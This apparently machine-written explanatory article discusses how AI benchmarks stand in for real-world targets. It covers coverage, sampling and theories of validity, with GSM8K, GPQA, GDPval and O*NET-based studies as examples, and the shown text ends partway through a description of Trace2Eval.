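# How benchmarks stand in for what they are meant to measure: proxy design, coverage and validity in AI evaluation

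## Benchmarks, proxies and targets: the basic terms

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to measure what a model can do, compare it with other models and track progress over time. Most of the benchmarks discussed below test large language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text and respond in writing to questions or instructions. The public usually sees the result as one number, such as the percentage of questions a model answered correctly.

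Almost everyone who reads a benchmark score wants to learn about something beyond the benchmark. A hospital that reads a model's score on 500 medical examination questions, for example, wants to know how the model would do with patients' records. The questions are a proxy, meaning they stand in for something the hospital cannot measure directly, or cannot measure in full.

### The parts of a benchmark

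GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a simple and well-known example. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 problems written by people, with 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. In a training problem reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total, which is 72.

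A single question like this is an item, sometimes called a "test item", "sample" or "example". An item can be much larger than a school problem, such as a software fault that the model has to repair. A benchmark also needs a scoring rule. GSM8K uses exact match, which means that a program finds the final number in the model's output and compares it with the answer key. Here, 72 earns a point and any other number earns nothing. The item scores are then combined into an aggregate, usually the plain average over all items. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, represent the results of any evaluation as a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. A system's headline score is then the average of its row.

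Exact-match scoring depends partly on how the program finds the answer, because models write out their working and the program has to pick the answer out of a long text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), a model comparison that still relies on GSM8K, uses a variant of the test with better extraction rules and applies both a strict and a flexible method. Answer keys can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain serious errors, and one of the three examples printed in their paper has such an error. In that problem, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six; three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. The correct answer is 14 left over, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11, so a model that did the sum correctly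 would lose the point.

### From phenomenon to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, breaks the reasoning behind a benchmark into four elements: a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is exact match. The claim is whatever someone concludes about the model from its score.

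Each step of this chain can lose something. GSM8K problems require nothing beyond early algebra, so they leave out proof and most of the rest of mathematics. Exact match checks only the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automating scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily instead of what they set out to measure.

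Claims also differ in how far they go beyond the evidence. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One person concludes that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. The same evidence gives fair support to the first claim and much weaker support to the second.

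The target is the ability, work or behaviour that a benchmark's user wants to draw a conclusion about. Some targets can be observed directly, such as how many of a textbook's questions a system answers correctly. Others, such as reasoning or trustworthiness, are constructs, which are abstract attributes that people infer from performance rather than observe. People can judge whether GSM8K is a good proxy only after they name the target.

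### Three gaps between a score and a conclusion

An invented example helps to separate the ways a score can mislead. A firm wants to know how often a model would work out the correct payment on its employees' expense claims. It commissions 100 typed word problems about expenses and gives each to the model once. The model gets 85 right. Because the example is invented, we can also give the figures that the firm cannot see.

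The score on these items is noisy because models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The model was lucky on this run, and if the firm ran the same 100 problems many times, the average would settle at 82 percent.

The next step is from those items to all similar items. The writer could have produced thousands of other problems from the same instructions, and these 100 happen to be slightly easy. The model would get 80 percent of all such problems right.

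The last step is from similar items to the real target. Only a fifth of real claims are as tidy as the word problems, and the model also gets 80 percent of those right. Another fifth arrive as photographs of receipts, and it gets 70 percent of them right. The other three fifths have a missing or contradictory line, and it gets 30 percent of those right. Weighted by how common each kind is, its accuracy on real claims is 48 percent.

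Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave names to the two middle quantities. Benchmark accuracy is expected performance on exactly the items in the benchmark (here 82). Generalized accuracy is expected performance on the wider population of items like them (here 80). With $S$ for the observed score, $B$ for benchmark accuracy, $G$ for generalized accuracy and $T$ for accuracy on the target, the total error splits into the three gaps:

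$$S - T = (S - B) + (B - G) + (G - T)$$

For the firm, that is 37 = 3 + 2 + 32. Now suppose it pays for 10,000 word problems of the same kind.

| Percent correct | 100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 85 | 80.5 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 82 | 80.3 |
| Generalized accuracy | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy on real claims | 48 | 48 |

With more items, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, and the usual 95 percent margin of error falls from about seven points to less than one. The 32-point gap between word problems and real claims does not change, so the firm has a much more precise number that is still wrong for its purpose. Running the original 100 problems many times would have achieved even less, because repetition removes the noise between runs but not the luck of having drawn easy items.

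According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises the work of Keller and colleagues, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but the data do not show that it would do better on new questions of the same kind.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why more items of the same kind cannot settle the wider claim. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text attached. Its success could reflect general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or skill at recognising patterns from familiar sources. All three explanations fit every item in the set, and they would fit thousands more written to the same recipe. They predict different results only when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires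 a search for current authorities, and the benchmark contains no task like that.

The subtraction above works because expense claims are a population of tasks that the firm could score in the same way as the word problems. A construct such as reasoning has no true percentage to subtract, so the last gap has to be judged by weighing evidence. Validity, discussed below, concerns that judgment.

### Coverage

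The firm's target distribution consists of all its claims and the share that each kind makes up. Coverage is how much of that distribution the benchmark's items reach, and people measure it in two ways that can give quite different answers. The first is to count the kinds of task present. The typed problems reach one kind out of three. A new benchmark with equal numbers of tidy, photographed and faulty claims would reach all three, but the model's expected score would be 60 percent, still 12 points too high. The second is to check whether the items match the frequencies of the target. A benchmark with 20 percent tidy, 20 percent photographed and 60 percent faulty claims would match them, and the model's expected score would be 48 percent, the same as its accuracy on real claims.

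To draw items in those proportions, the firm needs a list to draw from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. It could use last year's archive of claims. A frame rarely matches the target distribution exactly. The archive might leave out claims that managers settled informally, in which case no sample drawn from it would include them.

A benchmark can have poor coverage even when its items look suitable. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from them would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

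### Precision and validity

Precision is how little an estimate would vary if someone repeated the measurement. The repetition can use the same items or a fresh set, so it helps to say which kind of repetition a margin of error assumes. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores for a given use. A benchmark can therefore be valid for one claim and invalid for another.

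Truong and Koyejo illustrate the difference with a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg whoever steps on it, which makes it consistent but useless. Their AI example is a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. Scores barely change between runs, but the highest-scoring models are those whose training data included the site, so the benchmark measures memory of particular solutions. The presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination. A useful measure does still need to be consistent, because a scale whose readings varied at random could not track anybody's weight.

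Terminology for the kinds of validity varies between authors. The main ones, with examples that mostly follow Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, are these:

- *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. A GSM8K score has it for mathematical reasoning if models earn their points by working through the steps, and lacks it if they recall the answers.
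- *Content validity* is the degree to which the items represent all important parts of the target. A test of "coding ability" that consists only of completing Python functions does badly here, because it omits debugging, system design and code review.
- *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Models that do well on GSM8K should also tend to do well on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.
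- *Discriminant validity* is separation from measures of different things. GSM8K scores should follow MATH scores more closely than they follow scores on tests of commonsense knowledge.
- *Criterion validity* is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters in its own right. A benchmark for coding assistants has it if high scorers later prove more useful to working programmers.

For a well-defined job, criterion validity often comes close to settling whether a benchmark is valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of someone who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. That person should check that the score correlates strongly with skill at tax forms. But a trustworthy outcome to compare scores against can be hard to find. General intelligence has no agreed gold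 standard, and users' votes between two chatbots' answers, a popular proxy for quality, may reward the wrong things.

### What depends on the scores

Benchmarks influence which changes to a model developers count as improvements, and so the direction of research. Salaudeen and colleagues note that organisations also use them to allocate resources and direct further training. If a benchmark is a poor proxy, that training can raise scores without improving what the benchmark is meant to measure.

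Buyers rely on scores as well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, people treat a score as evidence of some hidden property when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a model or certify a system as safe.

Law and safety policy now rely on the same kind of evidence. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used its own set of evaluations to assess GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. It judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive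 biological questions than those of American reference models. These results indicate how much harm someone could do with GLM-5.2 only to the extent that the evaluations represent real misuse. Adding more questions of the same kind would not show how well they do.

### Four views and six questions

Researchers hold roughly four competing views about what makes a good proxy. The first is that evaluators should define the concept they want to measure, then support each step of the argument from score to claim. The second is that they should draw the test from the work or use it stands for. The third is that they should combine results from many benchmarks to infer latent abilities, which are unobserved quantities that a statistical model estimates from the pattern of scores. The fourth is that they should rely on the order in which a benchmark ranks models and put little weight on the scores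 themselves.

The views part on six questions:

1. Which population of tasks should a benchmark represent?
2. How far does a score generalise beyond the questions asked?
3. Does choosing hard or informative questions distort the measurement?
4. Do benchmarks agree so closely that coverage matters little?
5. Do higher scores predict better results in use?
6. Does a proxy stay valid once developers train models towards it, or once models can recognise it as a test?

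## View one: define the concept, then argue from the score to the claim

People use general-purpose models for many jobs that nobody has tested them on. A law firm might want contracts summarised in a house style that no benchmark covers. To guess how well a model will do, the firm has to reason from a more general ability, such as how well the model reads. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) noted the same problem in psychology in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody knows how well a test predicts it, so the forecast has to rest on what psychologists know about a general attribute, such as anxiety.

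This need for predictions about untested tasks is the best reason to treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument for a defined construct. Another reason is that people read words like "reasoning" in their everyday sense. As Freiesleben points out, they expect someone who reasons well to have related strengths, such as broad knowledge or a good memory. They carry those expectations over to a model described in the same words.

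The definition of the construct also determines which questions a benchmark should include. AIME, the calculator-free competition mentioned above, uses easy numbers, and Bean and colleagues treat this as a weakness when a benchmark reuses its questions. It is a weakness if mathematical reasoning includes accurate calculation, and the benchmark then needs extra questions with awkward numbers. But if mathematical reasoning means only finding a method that works, the easy numbers help, because a slip in multiplication is less likely to hide a good method.

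### Three accounts of validity

Theorists of testing disagree about what makes a test a valid measure of a construct. Freiesleben compares three accounts, all from psychology and education.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies show that the scores correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. That pattern fits the theory of anxiety and counts against the ambition explanation. On this account, a GSM8K score measures mathematical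 reasoning if it relates to other scores as a theory of mathematical reasoning predicts.

Samuel Messick (1989) defined validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this idea into a procedure. The evaluator first writes out the argument from the test responses to the conclusion, including its assumptions, and then judges whether the argument is complete and plausible.

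The third and simplest account comes from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because changes in temperature make the mercury expand or contract. In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom (2003) argued that earlier theorists had confused validity, which a test has or lacks, with validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid. For GSM8K to be a valid test of mathematical reasoning, models would have to have such an ability, and differences in it would have to cause the differences in their scores.

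### Why Freiesleben prefers the network, and how the others could answer

Freiesleben thinks the causal account requires too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of models, have found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but no robust mechanism for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben also objects that Messick and Kane explain how to check inferences from a reasoning score but give little help with saying what reasoning is.

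Freiesleben's own proposal starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported model of human cognitive abilities. It treats reasoning as a broad capability made up of narrower tasks and related to other capabilities. Evaluators would build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or solving logical syllogisms, and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. They would then compare scores across many models to check, for example, that reasoning rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

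Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest can happen. Either a benchmark is poor or the human theory does not fit language models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only starting to validate them carefully. But if researchers are free to blame either one, they may change the theory just to fit the scores. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity*, an article about psychology, lists after-the-fact changes to the network among the practices that weaken evidence of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl guarded against this by requiring anyone who changes the theory to test the new version on fresh data.

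A defender of the causal account could reply that Freiesleben has shown only that validity is hard to prove. Borsboom accepts that it is hard to prove or refute, but argues that this does not change what validity is. A more direct reply is that scores can fit a network for the wrong reason. If some developers trained their models on leaked answers to both reasoning tests and memory tests, those models would do well on both kinds of test and the rest would do worse. The two sets of scores would rise together as the theory predicts, but because of the leak. Freiesleben grants that correlations do not establish a cause. The counter-argument is that a real cause would produce correlations, so if a benchmark lacks them, its validity is still in doubt.

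Borsboom also doubts that psychologists ever had proper networks, and calls what they have "nomological sketchwork". Schimmack partly supports this complaint in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, arguing that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are. Freiesleben expects this to be easier for AI researchers, since they can give one model far more tests than any person would sit through, but they would still need a theory to build the network from.

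Defenders of Messick and Kane could say that many users never need a theory of reasoning. A firm that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence of how well it fills in tax forms. Kane agrees that a claim about an abstract ability typically does need a network, which can then form one part of the larger argument. Messick and Kane's account also covers what happens when people act on a score, and some theorists see that as a fault. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" has come to cover both what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified, and that these two concerns are incompatible.

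The three accounts conflict over what validity is, but an evaluator can start work without settling that. Kane's procedure can organise the argument, a network can define any abstract ability in it, and evidence about causes, where it exists, can strengthen the argument.

### One claim, step by step

Kane describes four kinds of inference between a test and a decision: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For example, a tutoring company might see its preferred model score 95 percent on GSM8K, conclude that the model can reason mathematically, and plan to let it check pupils' working.

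Scoring is the step from the model's written answers to the figure of 95 percent. For this step, the company needs evidence that the answer key is right and that the program extracts answers correctly. Mathematics teachers should also read a sample of the solutions, because the company cares about the reasoning and GSM8K scores only the final number. The test conditions matter too. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues warn that such differences in set-up can change scores, and suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring program to evaluate.

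Generalisation extends the result from the test problems to all problems of that kind. For this step, the company needs to know how the writers chose the problems, how large the margin of error is, and whether the model does equally well on new problems written to the same instructions. Bean and colleagues cite a test on which scores dropped significantly when models were given a new set of similar questions, probably because some models had seen the originals in training.

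The claim that the model "can reason mathematically" needs extrapolation, because it goes beyond school word problems. The company could test the model on proofs, geometry and problems with missing information. It could also check convergent and discriminant validity by comparing GSM8K scores with scores on other mathematics tests and on reading tests. Factor models, which explain many scores by a few underlying abilities, can add to this evidence. For this company, the most useful test would be whether the model can find the faulty step in a pupil's solution.

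The last inference leads to the decision to use the model with pupils. Even a model that reasons well might explain mistakes badly, or make pupils less willing to check their own work. Suppose a school uses a readiness test to decide which children should wait a year before starting kindergarten. To justify that policy, the school needs evidence that low-scoring children who wait do better than they would have done otherwise, not only that test scores correlate with later school performance. Similarly, the tutoring company needs to compare pupils who use the model with similar pupils who do not.

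### From a broad idea to something an evaluator can count

All this assumes that the company has said what it means by "reason mathematically". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how to reach such a definition, using a framework from political science. It begins with a background concept, the whole range of meanings people attach to a term. Evaluators narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to things they can observe. Once they have this definition, they build instruments, such as scoring rules and instructions for annotators, and use them to produce measurements.

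Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluators first choose which groups to cover, such as women or people with disabilities. They then use research in linguistics and psychology to identify patterns that make text demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and count how many times these patterns occur in a model's output. Because the definition is written down separately from the software, people who know nothing about machine learning can criticise it. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, and people with disabilities might point out that it also leaves out calling them "inspirational".

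According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often seem to go straight from a broad concept to a measurement instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, give only general definitions of a stereotype, so annotators had to rely on their own. They could disagree, for instance, about whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Mathematics benchmarks have a similar problem. The MATH paper describes its target in terms of problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Someone who treats both scores as measures of "mathematical reasoning" is combining two different concepts.

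### Matching the evidence to the claim

Most people who use benchmarks did not design them and must work with existing scores. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore start with the claim someone wants to make and ask whether it concerns a construct or a criterion, their word for something people can measure directly. They then ask whether the benchmark measured the same thing. The further the claim is from what the benchmark measured, the more evidence it needs.

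They apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table follows their analysis, which is limited to the evidence in the original GPQA paper.

| Claim about a model with a high GPQA score | Evidence the claim needs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| It answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences accurately | The questions cover the subjects, and the result holds in other settings | A check for omitted topics, and a comparison with other multiple-choice science tests |
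| It answers scientific questions well in general | As above, and GPQA scores predict success on the wider range of questions | Correlations with other measures, such as real graduate exams |
| It has general reasoning ability | As above, and scores follow other measures of reasoning and differ from measures of memory | Both of those comparisons |

The first claim is fairly well supported, since experts wrote the questions and clearly outperformed non-experts on them. The third has little support. This approach keeps a useful score from being rejected just because someone once overstated what it shows. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl on this point: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

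They also admit to a large gap. Claims about constructs need a nomological network, and nobody has yet worked one out for AI systems.

### What benchmark designers do in practice

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how far common practice is from this ideal. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

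Of the 445 articles, 78.2 percent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is a typical case. That leaves about 41 percent of the 445 with a widely accepted definition.

Evidence of validity was also patchy. It appeared in 53.4 percent of the articles, and 35.2 percent compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is about the least a network requires. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

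These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers had to make difficult judgments. Two reviewers each read a random sample of 46 papers, and their mean agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the same answer about 76 percent of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, disagreement among reviewers can't explain shortfalls this large, especially in statistical testing, which is comparatively easy to spot in a paper.

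Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the phenomenon precisely, state what it excludes and measure its parts separately. Where there is no agreed definition, it can help to say what the phenomenon is not, as in "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". For example, they consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics questions, but ask for more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Its creators wrote that the problems demand both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in either. Labelling how much of each skill every problem requires would help to tell these failures apart.

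### Why no benchmark can cover everything

Some targets may be too broad for this kind of repair, as Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title alludes to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold odd assortments of objects, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that researchers had similarly treated ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as if a limited collection could measure general progress in vision or language. Every dataset reflects the choices of particular people at a particular time. A benchmark with more tasks is still a specific collection, and a high score on it shows skill at those tasks.

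A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions because pollsters know who counts as a voter and can draw a sample from a list, so a benchmark's small size alone cannot be the problem. Cronbach and Meehl held that anyone who claims a test represents a body of content must likewise define the full set of possible items and sample from it systematically. Nobody can list all the tasks that make up "general ability", so nobody can show that a benchmark represents them. This is a strong argument against calling any single benchmark a test of general intelligence. It is weaker against researchers who infer a general ability from the way many scores vary together, because they do not claim to have sampled every task.

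### Progress without definitions

Cronbach and Meehl gave a good argument against the first view. They wrote that public validation is impossible unless the people who use a construct accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others and a second includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second will not convince the first. AI researchers may never agree on what "reasoning" or "harmlessness" means. Psychologists have studied intelligence for over a century, yet Borsboom mentions a study in which every theorist asked to define it gave a slightly different answer.

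Benchmarks have driven progress without such agreement. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that when a new training method or model design improves results on several benchmarks, it tends to improve results on new, practical tasks too. Shared tests such as ImageNet also gave universities and companies a common measure of progress. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that definitions are unnecessary.

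Wallach and colleagues have heard a version of this objection, that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough because people use AI systems in so many real settings. That shows why better measurement would be valuable, but not that definitions would produce it.

A better reply separates two uses of a benchmark. A developer comparing two training methods can often manage with a rough proxy, because the same flaws affect both results. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe to use with patients has no such comparison to rely on, so it needs to know what the score means, and it can't learn that from the history of progress on ImageNet.

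Under the first view, designers must state their definitions clearly enough for others to accept or reject them, but not everyone has to agree. Someone who rejects a benchmark's definition of harmlessness can then ignore the score or test the benchmark against a different definition.

The history of the thermometer, which Cronbach and Meehl use as an example, suggests that measurement can also begin with a vague definition. People first judged temperature by touch. They found that a column of mercury roughly agreed with their sense of heat, that different observers got the same reading, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading each time. The theory that explained these findings came later, and by then the thermometer had replaced touch as the standard. But people came to trust the thermometer because they kept checking it against other things, whereas nearly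 half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no evidence of validity.

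## View two: draw the test from the work or use it stands for

A firm that wants a model to fill in tax forms can draw a random sample of last year's forms, give them to the model and count how many it completes correctly. If the model gets 430 of 500 right, the firm can conclude that the model would get about 86 percent of all last year's forms right, give or take three points. The firm can calculate this estimate the same way a pollster does, without a theory of how reasoning relates to memory or reading.

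A sample of real work also brings in difficulties that a test writer would not have thought of. In the expense example, a random draw of 100 claims from the archive would have included about 60 with a missing or contradictory line, even if nobody at the firm had noticed how common such claims were. The result is also easier to check than a reasoning score, because a critic can ask to see the list of claims and how the firm drew from it, rather than having to argue about what "reasoning" means.

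Few designers work this way. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. About 41 percent used at least some tasks invented for the benchmark, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. This is partly because designers who sample real work need a list to draw from and a way to score work that has no answer key.

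### Five ways to choose the items

Many benchmarks combine two or more ways of choosing items, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100 percent. The shares come from Bean and colleagues, and the examples use the expense claims.

| Method | How the designer chooses | Example | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Takes whatever is easy to get | The claims in one manager's inbox | 39.3% |
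| Criterion | Keeps items that meet stated rules | Claims over $50 with a receipt attached | 46.2% |
| Targeted | Maps out the kinds of task and picks items for each | Claims that an auditor picks to show each common problem | 55.2% |
| Random | Lists all the tasks and lets chance choose | 100 claims drawn by lottery from the archive | 17.1%, including stratified |
| Stratified | Divides the list into groups and draws by lottery within each | 20 tidy, 20 photographed and 60 faulty claims | Counted with random |

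Convenience sampling carries the most obvious risk. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on searching legal documents, criticises earlier benchmarks meant to test whether a search system uses the context around a passage. Their designers largely reused items from older datasets, so the new tests could work only if the old data happened to capture the new ability. They also filtered the items by rules, but filtering cannot add anything the old data lacks.

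Unlike the other methods, random and stratified sampling give every task on the list a known chance of selection, so the firm can calculate a margin of error for the model's accuracy on all the firm's claims. Stratifying usually makes that margin smaller. If the firm draws 100 claims at random from the whole list, the margin around the model's true accuracy of 48 percent is 9.8 points. If it draws 20, 20 and 60 at random from the three groups, the margin falls to 8.8 points, because it can no longer draw too many tidy claims by luck. Bean and colleagues recommend both methods, and note that a small, well-sampled dataset can support better conclusions than a larger one.

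Sometimes no full list exists, and designers have to use their judgment. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they chose their problems. If they did not choose at random, it also asks them to discuss what that means for how far their conclusions generalise.

### GDPval: office work from 44 occupations

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of experienced professionals. It covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, OpenAI chose the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, except in retail, which supplied only four, for a total of 44. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

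The team decided which occupations were digital using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. A language model labelled each task as digital or manual, and an occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance, were digital. Rental clerks qualified with 64 percent. The model had labelled explaining rental fees as digital and greeting customers as manual, so the benchmark's choice of occupations depends partly on debatable labels.

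Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other people reviewed each task an average of five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and half of them would take an expert four hours or more.

The team published 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, and used them for scoring. It kept the other 1,100 private, which matters once developers train models towards a test. A grader from the same occupation sees the request and ranks two or more unlabelled products, at least one by a model and one by a human expert. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the original 2025 results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which is now several generations old. Graders judged its work as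 good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. The blinding was imperfect, since graders could sometimes guess from a file's style which model had produced it, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed 71 percent of the time.

GDPval is much closer to paid work than exam questions are, but it is not a random sample of that work. The team chose sectors and occupations by rule, and the experts chose which of their own tasks to write up. Each occupation supplies 30 tasks, even though general and operations managers together earn about $477 billion a year and concierges about $1.8 billion. A plain average over the tasks therefore weights every occupation equally, rather than by total wages or hours worked.

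The benchmark's coverage depends on how finely one divides the work. The 220 published tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET (63 percent), but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks against which the team compared them (14 percent). Both figures are accurate, but quoting only the first makes the benchmark sound far more complete than quoting only the second.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out physical work, private company software and conversations with colleagues, and that each request states everything the worker needs to know. To test how much this context matters, they cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5, one of the models they tested, did worse on the shorter prompts because it struggled to work out the missing context. The full prompts therefore probably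 overstate how well a model would do in jobs where requests come with little explanation.

### Thousands of tasks from a job database

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, cover far more kinds of work in much less depth. The first version, from spring 2026, described an ongoing project to evaluate models on more than 10,000 O*NET tasks. The July revision analyses the 6,648 tasks for which they had enough data.

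The researchers started with 18,786 tasks in O*NET and asked GPT-4 which ones a language model could speed up by at least 10 percent. That left 11,768. GPT-5 then wrote six scenarios for each task, each about 150 words long and answerable in text alone. Dropping tasks without enough valid scenarios left about 11,500. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that a scenario was realistic and representative, then rated five models' answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

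Across 60,845 ratings of 41 models, 60 percent of answers reached that level, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. These figures pool models released between June 2023 and August 2025, so they don't measure the performance of any single system, including the best current ones.

The breakdown by type of job shows how a sampling rule can affect what a score means. The success rate was highest for installation, maintenance and repair, at 69 percent, and lowest for legal work, at just under 50 percent. The study had excluded purely physical tasks, such as replacing a boiler, so the 69 percent describes the writing and planning that repair workers do, which may be a small part of their day. Excluding those tasks leaves out much less of legal work.

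The study also replaced real documents with scenarios written by a model. Workers could reject an unrealistic scenario, but they could not add the muddled files and half-finished conversations that came with their own jobs. They picked tasks from a list for their occupation, so the 6,648 tasks are those workers had chosen so far, not a random sample of the pool. The study gives much better evidence than GDPval about breadth, but weaker evidence about any particular job.

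### Trace2Eval: from a usage log to a test

O*NET describes what people do at work, which may differ a lot from what they ask an AI system to do. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws its test from a log of real requests to coding agents, which are AI systems that can read and edit files and run programs for a user. Each step in building the test affects what the final score means.

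They first collected about 20,000 anonymised sessions from June and July 2026, sampled at random with roughly the same number from each day. A language model identified 14,603 of these as requests about code. It then labelled each request on six axes, with 171 categories in total. Two axes describe the type of task, one broadly (such as programming) and one in detail (such as bug fixing). Two more describe the technical field in the same way. The last two record the setting, such as finance or games, and the user's role, such as software developer or product manager.

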